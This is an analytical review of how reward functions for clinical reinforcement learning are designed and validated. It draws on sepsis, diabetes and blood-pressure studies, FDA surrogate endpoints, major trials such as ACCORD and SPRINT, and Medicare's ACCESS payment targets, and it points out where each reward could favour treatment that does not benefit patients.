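Decisions show what clinicians did, but their notes also say how they thought it went. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, built a reward from discharge summaries, using 25,370 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis. A language model read each summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5:

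1. sudden death, with elements that treatment might have changed
2. death after a long or largely irreversible decline
3. survival with severe lasting damage, or close to the end of life
4. survival with partial recovery
5. survival with good recovery

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment. Tan and colleagues then paired up stays and counted the one with the higher score as preferred. They fitted a reward to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, weighting each pair by

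(difference in scores) × (relevance of the first summary) × (relevance of the second)

A pair scored 5 and 2, with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, gets a weight of 2.16. A pair scored 5 and 4, with both ratings at 0.5, gets 0.25. The fitting also required a larger gap in total reward when a pair's scores were further apart. The resulting neural network gives a reward for every four-hour step, based on 48 measurements and the doses of fluid and vasopressor.

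Tan and colleagues capped extreme values and used the tanh function to keep each step's reward between −1 and 1. This can favour several small improvements over one large one, as can the lactate term in Raghu and colleagues' sepsis reward.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries using the same definitions. The language model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time, so the model applied the scale about as well as clinicians did. This agreement doesn't show that the scale itself is right, because the researchers chose it when they wrote the instructions. The scale ranks every survivor above everyone who died, which conflicts with how most of Rubin and colleagues' patients rated life on a breathing machine. It also ranks a slow, inevitable death above a sudden one, which may fairly reflect the quality of care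 but isn't obviously what a patient would prefer.

To test the reward, Tan and colleagues trained policies on it and on several standard rewards, using the same learning method. They measured how far each patient's actual doses were from each policy's recommendations and related this distance to the patient's outcomes, adjusting for age, SOFA score and four other measures of initial condition. This avoids comparing reward points on different scales. The table shows the difference in outcome for each extra standard deviation of distance.

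| Reward behind the policy | Organ-support-free days in the first week | Hours until shock resolved | Odds of death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 | × 1.62 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 | × 1.65 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | −0.64 | +5.4 | × 1.65 |
| None (random doses) | +0.21 | −4.2 | × 0.99 |

Patients whose care was closer to the summary-based policy spent more days alive without organ support and came out of shock sooner. These associations were stronger than those for the other rewards, while the association with mortality was about the same. The pattern also held in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though the differences in support-free days and shock were smaller. When the researchers shuffled the scores among patients before fitting the reward, its correlations with the outcomes almost vanished, so the scores carry information.

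The bottom row of the table, however, is a reason for caution. Patients whose treatment was further from the random policy came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner, even though random doses contain no medical knowledge and distance from them should predict nothing. This association is more than half the size of the summary-based policy's. Tan and colleagues call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent. A likely explanation is that a random policy is, on average, furthest from patients who got either no drugs or the highest doses, and the many patients who got little or nothing were healthier in ways the adjustment did not capture.

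The same bias could make the summary-based policy look better than it is, because that policy recommends minimal treatment for less sick patients. Two of the outcomes also depend directly on the treatment. A day on a vasopressor doesn't count as support-free, and shock doesn't count as resolved until the drug has stopped. A policy that recommends less vasopressor will therefore tend to match the care of patients who score well on both outcomes, whether or not using less of the drug helped them.

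The reward itself may reflect this bias. It consistently penalised higher doses in patients with SOFA scores below 5. That penalty is clinically plausible, but a program would also learn it if doctors gave more drugs to patients who were sicker than their scores suggested.

Discharge summaries contain things that measurements leave out, such as whether a patient responded to treatment or left hospital with new limitations. But doctors write them after they know how the stay ended. A doctor might describe the same six hours of low blood pressure as "brief vasopressor support" if the patient survived and as the start of "refractory shock" if the patient died. The program would then learn from what looks like a judgement about the treatment but actually reflects the outcome. The scale makes this more likely because it includes whether a death was inevitable, which is easier to believe once the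 death has happened.

Timing is also a problem because the summary covers the whole hospital stay, while the reward covers at most 72 hours around the diagnosis of sepsis. If a patient recovers from sepsis and catches pneumonia two weeks later, the poor score still counts against the early doses. Tan and colleagues suggest using notes from throughout the stay in future work. Researchers could measure the effect of hindsight by comparing scores from notes written before the outcome was known with scores from the discharge summary.

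### Treating overrides as preferences

Historical records show the treatment a clinician chose but not the alternatives they considered. When a clinician rejects or changes a program's recommendation, both options are on record. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose learning a reward from these overrides in long-term care for conditions such as heart failure. Their company, Altitude, developed the idea while running such a recommendation system.

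They divide overrides by cause. A clinician may have information that the program lacks, disagree with its judgement, lack time, be following a clinic protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. Only disagreement with the program's judgement should change the reward directly. In their main example, the program recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital stays for heart failure. A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on one refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If many colleagues do the same, a simple program will treat the referrals as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it.

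To prevent this, Singh and colleagues give every clinician a capability score κ between 0 and 1, separately for each area of medicine and updated over time. The weight of a clinician's choice is

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Here β₀ is the weight that everyone gets and β₁ is the extra weight for capability. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians have a score of 0.2 and override the drug, while the other 15 have a score of 0.9 and accept it. The reward will favour the drug only if the acceptances carry more weight in total:

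15(β₀ + 0.9β₁) > 35(β₀ + 0.2β₁)

This requires β₁ to be more than about three times β₀. The proposal gives no values for either, and nobody has yet justified any, so it is unclear whether its central correction works.

The same β also sets how reliably a clinician chooses the better option. A low β makes choices closer to random, but it never makes the worse option more likely than the better one. In the proposal's hypothetical example, early-career nurse practitioners override a mostly correct recommendation 80% of the time, which random error can't explain. Avoiding an unfamiliar drug is a consistent tendency, so the formula would need a separate term for it.

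The program's method of estimating capability is a bigger concern. It starts from a clinician's credentials and experience, then raises their score when the current reward predicts their choices well and lowers it when it doesn't. It then updates the reward, giving more weight to clinicians with high scores, and repeats the process. Capability scores therefore depend partly on agreement with the program. An expert who often overrides the program for good reasons could lose influence, and if the highest-rated clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting reinforces it.

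Singh and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and the risk of shared bias. They also point out that once the program stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept it, so the program may never receive evidence that dropping it was a mistake. If experienced clinicians treat minority patients differently without a clinical reason, the program could learn to do the same, and the proposal doesn't yet include a safeguard against this.

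There is no evidence yet that the method works. Singh and colleagues say that validation is under way and that their figures for the volume of data are illustrative. They expect 400 to 600 recommendations per clinician per week. In a 40-hour week, that is one every four to six minutes, on top of seeing patients. Clinicians would probably accept many of them without much thought, and the proposal itself includes a clinician who accepts 95% this way.

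Their main protection against circularity is to check the learned reward against what happened to patients. If the treatments it prefers are associated with worse outcomes in held-out data, they reject it and start again. They stress that this needs careful causal analysis, since a patient hospitalized after a referral might have been hospitalized anyway. The check also requires choosing an outcome, and their examples include blood pressure after 30 days and hospital stays within 90 days. A clinician who treats blood pressure aggressively might do well on the first and badly on the second if some patients faint and break a hip, so the choice of outcome could decide which rewards pass.

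## Using outcomes defined for drug regulation and clinical trials

An outcome check like the one Singh and colleagues propose is more convincing when the people training the program didn't define the outcome themselves. Drug regulators and trial researchers have already defined many outcomes that developers can use in reward functions.

HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months, has a fixed definition, so researchers can't adjust it after seeing which policy performs best. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2023), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies testing diabetes drugs, recommends using a certified test, usually in a central laboratory, after at least 12 weeks on a stable dose. Anyone can comment on the draft, and the FDA has no stake in whether a particular program looks good. But the guidance doesn't specify how to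 weigh a lower HbA1c against a death or a faint, so whoever builds a composite reward still has to choose the weights.

### What FDA accepts, and for which drugs

HbA1c is a surrogate endpoint, which FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* defines as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. FDA classifies surrogates by the evidence behind them:

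- *Candidate* surrogates are still under evaluation.
- *Reasonably likely* surrogates have a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data. They can support accelerated approval of drugs for serious diseases, and researchers collect further data afterwards.
- *Validated* surrogates have a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that changing them predicts a specific benefit. FDA accepts them as evidence of benefit.

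Surrogates are common in drug approval. FDA based 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on one. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists those it currently accepts, including these three, all for traditional approval:

| Condition | Surrogate | Kind of drug |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Blood pressure | Any mechanism |
| Distributive shock, which includes septic shock | Blood pressure | Adrenergic drugs and vasopressin-type drugs |
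| Type 1 and type 2 diabetes | HbA1c | Glucose-lowering drugs |

The last column limits what a reward designer can borrow. FDA decides case by case whether to accept a measure, depending on the disease, the patients, how the drug works and what other treatments exist. For osteoporosis in men, it accepts bone density as the main measure only after trials in postmenopausal women have shown that the drug has an effect on spinal fractures.

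The entry for shock is directly relevant to the OVISS reward. A company can get a vasopressin-type drug approved by showing that it raises blood pressure, but the evidence that such drugs save lives is weak. The entry therefore supports using blood pressure as a sign that the drug has its immediate effect, but does not justify letting a rise in pressure offset a risk of death.

The evidence behind an entry is also hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, complains in *Confirming Hope* that the table gives no justification for its surrogates. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a study of 37 of the table's markers across 21 chronic diseases. High blood pressure (ten studies) and type 2 diabetes (nine) were among the better-studied conditions.

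### Showing that a surrogate predicts benefit

Correlation isn't enough to validate a surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter definition, which *Informed decision‐making* reviews. A test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a multiple sclerosis study, lists the four conditions that researchers check in practice:

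1. The treatment improves the outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no further significant effect on the outcome.

If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the idea behind the fourth condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Suppose 14% of patients with high blood pressure and 6% of those with normal pressure have a stroke. On placebo, half the patients have high pressure and half have normal pressure, so 10% have a stroke. On the drug, seven in eight reach normal pressure, so 7% have a stroke. The condition holds if the rates within each group are the same with and without the drug. If 8% of the patients who reached normal pressure on the drug had a stroke, rather than 6%, the drug would be doing some harm that blood pressure doesn't capture.

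The fourth condition is difficult to establish. The treatment effect may lose significance after adjustment for the surrogate only because the trial is too small, and *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* cites this lack of power as a main obstacle. Most drugs act in more than one way, yet the surrogate has to account for the treatment's entire effect, a standard that *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls "very high, and probably unrealistic".

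Researchers therefore often plot treatments' effects on the surrogate against their effects on the outcome across many trials, to see how well the first predicts the second. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues, 2016) combined 123 trials and found about 20% fewer major cardiovascular events for every 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure.

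That figure could help set a weight. A 10 mmHg reduction prevents about four events per 100 people when each has a 20% risk of such an event, but only about one when the risk is 5%. A reward that gives the same points per mmHg for every patient would therefore encourage too much treatment of people at low risk.

### CAST, ACCORD and SPRINT

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its main comparison included only patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug in an initial test. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the results for two of the drugs. Over an average of ten months, 63 of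 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could trigger fatal rhythms. A program rewarded for suppressing the beats would have learned to prescribe the drugs. The mistake might not have been visible in past records, because patients whose beats were easy to suppress may have been healthier to begin with.

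The ACCORD trial is a harder case because its surrogate, HbA1c, is validated. Researchers assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and high cardiovascular risk to either an intensive HbA1c target (below 6.0%) or a standard one (7.0% to 7.9%). *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008) reports that median HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The researchers stopped intensive treatment early.

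A reward based on the fall in HbA1c would give the intensive group 1.7 points per patient and the standard group 0.6. Adding a penalty for death would reverse that ranking only if the penalty for one death were more than about 105 times the reward for a one-point fall in HbA1c.

HbA1c remains valid after ACCORD as a surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. The FDA accepts it for that purpose based on two earlier trials, but this validation never covered survival. The cause of the extra deaths in ACCORD is still unclear. Severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) was about three times as common in the intensive group, but later analyses did not establish that it caused them.

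*A Randomized Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* (2015) reports that a lower blood-pressure target reduced major cardiovascular events and deaths in the SPRINT trial. The trial compared systolic targets below 120 and below 140 mmHg in 9,361 people with raised blood pressure and a high cardiovascular risk but no diabetes. In the lower-target group, 243 people had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 319 in the other group (hazard ratio 0.75, 0.64 to 0.89), and 155 died, compared with 210 (0.73, 0.60 to 0.90). Acute kidney injury and dangerously low blood pressure were more common with the lower target, so even here a reward based on blood pressure alone would omit some of the treatment's harms.

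ACCORD and SPRINT are more useful to reward designers than a typical approval trial. An approval trial usually compares one drug with a placebo, whereas doctors in these two trials had instructions to keep adjusting several drugs until a measurement reached a target. That policy is close to what a program would follow if its reward were the same target. How well the trials support such a reward still depends on whether the program copies their details. SPRINT's staff measured blood pressure with an automatic device after five minutes of rest, and ordinary clinic readings tend to be higher, so a program that aims for 120 mm Hg on clinic readings would treat patients more aggressively than SPRINT did.

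### From one drug to any available treatment

Regulators' acceptance of HbA1c as a surrogate for glucose-lowering drugs is weak evidence that it is a valid measure when other treatments change it. In people with kidney failure, for example, drugs that stimulate red blood cell production can lower HbA1c without lowering blood sugar, because younger red cells have had less time to collect glucose. A program that managed both diabetes and anaemia, and was rewarded for lowering HbA1c, could earn reward this way. A trial of one diabetes drug avoids the problem because, as FDA recommends, researchers keep patients' other glucose-lowering drugs at stable doses and account for any change.

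When deciding whether to approve a diabetes drug, FDA also weighs the size of the fall in HbA1c against the drug's risks, and it warns that a small fall may not justify serious risks. If a researcher copies only the endpoint into a reward, the program is not trained to weigh those risks.

FDA's rules on hypoglycaemia suggest a better design. Because a company could reduce hypoglycaemia by letting blood sugar run high, it must show that average blood sugar control stayed about the same before it can claim a reduction. The estimated HbA1c must be no more than 0.1 percentage points worse than in the comparison group, and the confidence interval must exclude a difference of 0.3. Limiting HbA1c while testing hypoglycaemia avoids deciding how many hypoglycaemic episodes a point of HbA1c is worth. Reward designers could do the same by minimising severe hypoglycaemia subject to a limit on HbA1c.

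### A reward for blood sugar, blood pressure and heart risk

*Personalized Multimorbidity Management for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Ryzhov and colleagues, 2020) used a reward built from HbA1c, systolic blood pressure and the Framingham score, which estimates ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The study used the records of 16,665 patients in New York. At each visit the program chose among drugs for blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol.

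The reward for HbA1c depends on the change between consecutive visits and on how high the level was to start with. As printed, the formula has the wrong sign and would reward increases. This is probably a misprint, since the article describes the reward as a reduction. With the sign corrected, it is

(HbA1c now − HbA1c next) × (HbA1c now − 5.6) / 1.58

when both values are at least 5.6%, and zero otherwise. The blood-pressure formula has the same form, with a threshold of 120 mmHg.

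Multiplying by the current level makes improvement count for more in patients with worse control, but it also rewards unstable control more than stable control. If HbA1c falls from 9% to 7%, the reward is 4.3 points, and if it then rises back to 9%, the penalty is only 1.8. The early sepsis reward had the same problem with lactate.

The thresholds are a bigger concern. The article's stated aim is to lower HbA1c towards 6.5%, but the reward function gives credit for reductions down to 5.6%, which is below the target that increased deaths in ACCORD. It also has no penalty for hypoglycaemia, although Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward should include such adverse events.

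The evidence for 120 mmHg is better, although SPRINT excluded people with diabetes. ACCORD tested that target in 4,733 of its participants and found no significant reduction in cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 0.88, 0.73 to 1.06). BPROAD, a Chinese trial in 12,821 people with type 2 diabetes, reported a significant reduction (0.79, 0.69 to 0.90) in 2024, four years after Zheng and colleagues' study.

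The Framingham score has the same weakness as the predicted risk of death in Peng and colleagues' sepsis reward, because one of its inputs is whether a person takes blood-pressure drugs. In the published equation for men, someone who starts a drug at a systolic pressure of 140 mmHg must lower it below about 119 mmHg before his score improves. If the program's reward updated this input at every visit, it would penalise starting the drug in many patients who benefit from it. Systolic pressure is also an input to the score, so the composite reward counts it twice.

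Zheng and colleagues subtracted each reward's mean and divided by its standard deviation before combining the three. The weights therefore depend on how much each measurement happened to vary. In a health system where blood pressure varied less from visit to visit, each mmHg would count for more, even if patients there cared about the same things.

These weights affected the results. The program most often disagreed with doctors by recommending a statin, which lowers cholesterol, when they had prescribed metformin for blood sugar. In those 1,272 visits, the estimated HbA1c was 0.15 points higher and the cardiovascular risk 2.4 percentage points lower. That may be a fair trade, but many patients take both drugs, and a doctor would want to know why the program chose between them. In patients aged 60 or under, the disagreements had the opposite effect: HbA1c was 0.23 points lower, but estimated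 cardiovascular risk was 2.0 percentage points higher.

The reported improvement in blood pressure control is weaker than it looks. Where the program and the doctors disagreed, the share of visits with systolic pressure above 140 fell from 20.5% to 9.6%, but average pressure fell by only 0.18 mmHg. Zheng and colleagues estimated the result of the program's choice by averaging the results of similar visits where doctors had made that choice. If nine similar patients have a pressure of 130 and one has 150, the average is 132, and the reading above 140 is lost. Comparing such averages with individual readings can therefore show fewer high values even when treatment has no effect. The standard errors in the article imply a spread of about 10 mmHg for the averages and 16 for the real readings, so averaging probably explains much of the improvement.

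The visits in the hospital records also didn't follow the protocol that makes HbA1c a reliable endpoint. Patients had 77 recorded visits on average, so even if every patient had been followed for all nine years of the study, visits would have averaged about six weeks apart. FDA recommends waiting twice that long after a dose settles. Many of the changes in HbA1c therefore partly reflect blood sugar from before the prescription they were credited to.

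### Time in range

Automated insulin delivery systems connect a glucose sensor to a pump and adjust the dose every few minutes. HbA1c changes too slowly to guide these adjustments, and because it reflects average glucose, it doesn't show swings. Someone who spends half the day at 50 mg/dL and half at 250 has the same average as someone who stays at 150. RAPS reports that the American Diabetes Association raised this objection with the FDA.

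Developers mostly aim for *time in range*, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) used it as the main outcome in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, where an automated system raised it by 11 percentage points compared with a sensor and an ordinary pump. Some evidence also links time in range to complications. In *Validation of Time in Range as an Outcome Measure for Diabetes Clinical Trials*, Beck, Bergenstal and colleagues (2019) reanalysed fingerstick readings from an older trial and found that the rate of worsening eye disease was 64% higher for every 10 percentage points less time in range. Because this is an association between patients, it is relevant to Prentice's third condition but not to his fourth.

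FDA has not accepted time in range to the same extent as HbA1c. Its surrogate table does not list time in range for any adult condition. The 2023 draft guidance, which FDA has still not finalised, lists measures from glucose sensors as additional efficacy endpoints. FDA's *Submitting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data in Clinical Trials* (2026) gives time in range as an example of an endpoint a company might choose, but it sets no standard definitions for such endpoints and doesn't cover systems that dose insulin automatically. All these documents concern drugs and biological products, whereas FDA regulates insulin pumps and their dosing software as medical devices.

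A shared definition of the range hasn't produced a shared reward. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) subtracts 3 points for time below 70 mg/dL, 2 for time above 250 and 1 for time between 180 and 250. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.2 points for a reading between 90 and 140 and 0.1 for the rest of the range, provided the patient takes no action at that step. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) uses a risk index:

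risk = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln glucose)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The table shows how each treats the same reading.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Time in range | Penalties for time out of range | Bonus for a narrow range | Risk index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 175 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 200 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 12 |
| 300 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 34 |

Under the penalties, a glucose reading of 65 mg/dL is worse than one of 300, but on the risk index 300 is more than three times as bad as 65. Time in range counts the two equally, although 65 calls for a snack and a lasting 300 can lead to a medical emergency. *GUIDE* (2026) uses a reward that peaks in the middle of the range and falls linearly towards each end.

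The designs also handle extremely low glucose differently. The study with the risk index adds a penalty of 15,000 when predicted glucose is 39 mg/dL or below, whereas the index's value at 40 mg/dL is only 36. The study that penalises time out of range estimates that time from ten points between consecutive readings, which are eight hours apart overnight. If glucose is 100 mg/dL at bedtime and 120 mg/dL in the morning, the reward does not penalise a dangerous low at 3 a.m.

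*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) trained on a risk index and reported time in range separately. Reporting time in range helps readers compare studies, but both measures come from the same glucose readings, so agreement between them adds little evidence of criterion validity.

### Organ-support-free days

Intensive-care trials often combine death and recovery in a single number. REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia and COVID-19, counted the days out of 21 that a patient spent without organ support such as a ventilator or vasopressors. Patients who died in hospital scored −1.

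The trial's statisticians treated these scores as ranks, with death the worst outcome and no support-free days the next worst. Scoring death as −100 instead of −1 would therefore give the same result. A reinforcement learning program averages its rewards, so the number chosen for death determines how heavily death counts against the other outcomes.

The death of a patient who would have survived with 15 support-free days lowers the score by 16 points. A policy that causes one such death breaks even if it gives 16 other survivors one more support-free day each. One day is then worth 6.25 percentage points of survival, compared with half a percentage point under the ventilator reward of −1 per day and ±100 for survival and death. The score gives the least weight to saving the sickest patients. The death of a patient who would have survived after 21 days of support lowers it by only one point,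 so one more support-free day for another survivor offsets that death. Some trials score death as zero, in which case saving such a patient adds nothing to the score.

Researchers who use this outcome as a reward should keep the count of days but set the penalty for death separately and justify it. As with the support-free days in Tan and colleagues' evaluation, they also have to account for the possibility that a program could improve the count simply by giving less vasopressor.

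### The smallest change that matters

Trial researchers also use the *minimum clinically important difference*, the smallest change in a measure that patients would notice and consider worthwhile. The St George's Respiratory Questionnaire, for example, scores the effect of lung disease on daily life from 0 to 100, and its usual minimum difference is 4 points. The minimum difference is about 30 metres for the distance that people with lung disease can walk in six minutes.

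Reward designers can use these figures to put different outcomes on a common scale. If they divide each change by its minimum difference, 4 points on the questionnaire and 30 metres of walking each add 1 to the reward. This is better than dividing by the standard deviation, because the unit relates to something patients notice. But patients can value one minimum difference more than another, so the designers would still have to ask them how the two compare.

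Using the minimum difference as a cut-off causes more trouble. Suppose the reward is 1 for each patient who improves by at least 4 points on the questionnaire. A treatment that improves ten patients by 3 points each gets a total reward of 0. One that improves five patients by 4 points and makes the other five worse by 3 gets a total reward of 5, although the average patient gains only half a point. FDA advises against using similar cut-off measures, such as the share of patients with an HbA1c below 7%, as a trial's main analysis because they are hard to interpret. Medicare nevertheless ties part of its outcome-aligned payments to whether patients meet set targets.

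## Using outcomes defined by payers

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has traditionally paid for each visit, test or procedure. In July 2026 it began testing ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), which pays organisations a fixed yearly amount per patient to manage chronic conditions using technology such as connected blood-pressure cuffs. They receive the full amount only if enough of their patients reach set health targets. Sutton and Shiff (2025) argue for this approach in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, written on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. They say that paying for activities can limit innovation and raise costs, whereas paying for outcomes gives clinicians more freedom in how they provide care.

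A developer who needs a reward function could use these targets. CMS has already chosen the outcomes and set the thresholds, and payments depend on them.

### Altitude's three milestones

In May 2026, two months before ACCESS began, the Altitude researchers behind the proposal to learn from clinicians' overrides put forward a reward of this kind. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, describe a program for managing conditions such as high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. It chooses clinical actions, such as raising a dose, and operational ones, such as contacting a patient who missed an appointment. The clock starts when a patient's readings are first out of control, and the program earns points at three milestones:

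1. a first meaningful improvement, such as a fall of 15 mmHg in systolic blood pressure or one percentage point in HbA1c
2. a larger improvement short of control, or a completed step in treatment, such as reaching the full dose of a drug
3. control, which the patient has to sustain for a set period

The reward after each measurement is

reward = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + w₃M₃ − cost of the action

M₁ is 1 at the measurement where the patient first reaches the first milestone and 0 at every other measurement. M₂ and M₃ work the same way for the other two milestones, so each milestone adds points only once. A later milestone never has a smaller weight than an earlier one. The cost covers the burden on clinicians and patients as well as operating expenses.

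The milestones are meant to give the program more feedback. Singh and colleagues assume that about half of patients reach the first milestone within a year and a fifth reach control. The program would then get roughly one positive reward per patient per year, compared with 0.2 if only control counted and about 0.01 if the reward depended on mortality.

The paper claims that most rewards in the field have only clinical face validity, whereas its own reward "inherits its validity from CMS itself". It says that even the weights don't come from analysts, because ACCESS gives roughly equal weight to a minimum improvement and to full control, so w₁ and w₃ should be about equal.

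The researchers have a commercial interest in this claim, because Altitude's recommendation system would be easier to sell if buyers took Medicare's rules as proof that its reward was sound. They also cite an actuarial model in which shortening the time patients' conditions are uncontrolled accounts for about 60% of a chronic-care platform's financial value. The model is evidence about what organisations earn, and the researchers accept that it doesn't validate their method. Readers can check the claim about CMS against the agency's documents.

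### How ACCESS pays

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the rules that apply until the end of 2027. Most clinical measures have two targets, and meeting either one is enough. *Control* is a fixed threshold, and *minimum improvement* is a change from the patient's starting point. The table shows the targets for people with diabetes, kidney disease or artery disease, next to Altitude's definitions of control.

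| Measure | CMS: minimum improvement | CMS: control | Altitude: control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Fall of 15 mmHg | Below 130 mmHg | Below 130 mmHg, and diastolic below 80 |
| HbA1c, in diabetes | Fall of 1 percentage point | Below 7.5% | Below 7.0% |
| LDL cholesterol | Fall of 30 mg/dL | Below 100 mg/dL, or below 70 with artery disease | Below 70 mg/dL, looser at lower risk |
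| Weight | Fall of 5% | Body mass index below 30 and no more than 5% gain | None |
| Kidney tests | None | None | Stable tests on a full course of treatment |

A patient with diabetes whose HbA1c falls from 8.0% to 7.3% meets Medicare's target. Altitude's threshold is 7.0%, so that patient still counts as uncontrolled, and the program can earn more points by intensifying treatment. Singh and colleagues allow looser targets for frail patients, and 7.0% is well above the intensive target that increased deaths in ACCORD. But they took the 7.0% threshold from treatment guidelines, so its validity can't come from CMS.

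For the kidney measures, organisations only have to submit the test results, because CMS found too much variation in how the disease progresses and too little clinical agreement on how to set a target. Singh and colleagues nevertheless count a 30% fall in albumin (a protein that damaged kidneys leak into urine) as an example of their second milestone.

In ACCESS, a patient counts as a success only if the organisation reports every required measure on time and the patient meets every target. CMS gives no credit for partial success. A patient with four targets and an independent 80% chance of meeting each has a 41% chance of meeting all four.

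Payment then depends on the organisation's whole panel of patients. For people in the early track, which covers high blood pressure and combinations of milder risk factors, the full amount in the first year is $360. Medicare's share is 80%, or $288. CMS pays half of that share in monthly instalments and withholds the other $144 until the year is over. If at least 50% of the panel succeeded, the organisation gets all the withheld money. Below that, according to CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026), it gets a proportion:

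proportion paid = success rate / 50%

With 100 patients, CMS withholds $14,400. The organisation earns $288 of this for each success, up to a maximum of 50 successes, so 40 successes earn it $11,520, or 80% of the amount withheld.

CMS has changed some of these rules and may do so again. CMS's earlier *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* gives a 10 mmHg fall in blood pressure as an example of a target, but the payment rules require 15 mmHg. It also describes a success threshold that rises each year an organisation takes part, but CMS has now set the threshold at 50% for everyone through 2027. If CMS raised it to 60% in 2028, the sixtieth success in a panel of 100 would start to earn money, although it would matter no more to the patient than before.

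In September 2026 CMS announced more tracks for its ACCESS model (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). They will cover heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation from spring 2027, according to Mondaq's *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions*. Palliative-care specialists quoted in Hospice News' *CMS Adds New Chronic Condition Options to ACCESS Model* (2026) say that CMS has not yet updated its application documents for the new groups. Altitude's proposal already covers heart failure, so that part of its reward has had no Medicare target to use.

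### Where the reward and the payment differ

Suppose one patient's systolic pressure falls from 131 to 129 mmHg and another's falls from 160 to 146. The first patient meets the control target, but the second misses both that target and the minimum improvement target, which would have required 145. If every 10 mmHg reduction prevents about 20% of major cardiovascular events, as the pooled trials suggest, the first patient's risk falls by about 4% and the second's by about 27%. ACCESS therefore counts only the first patient, who gained much less. It would also count someone whose pressure rose from 115 to 129, since staying below the threshold is enough.

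Altitude's reward has similar cut-offs. At the first milestone, a fall of 14 mmHg earns nothing, while a fall of 15 mmHg earns the full w₁. With equal weights, moving from 131 to a sustained 129 mmHg earns as much as moving from 160 to 145 mmHg.

The reward differs from ACCESS in other respects. CMS treats minimum improvement and control as alternatives, so once a patient has gone from 160 to 145, reaching 129 adds nothing to the payment. Altitude's reward adds points for both. Singh and colleagues justify equal weights by the equal standing of the two targets, but a reward that matched ACCESS would give one point for reaching either or both. The middle milestone has no counterpart in ACCESS, and with equal weights it supplies a third of the points.

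The timing of the measurements also differs. CMS bases payment on a final measurement, which organisations in these tracks can submit from 90 days before the end of the year, and uses the quarterly measurements only for monitoring, audit and evaluation. Altitude's program receives its points the first time a patient reaches a milestone. If a patient's blood pressure drops to 145 mmHg in the third month but returns to 160 by the end of the year, the program still receives w₁, even though the patient doesn't meet Medicare's target.

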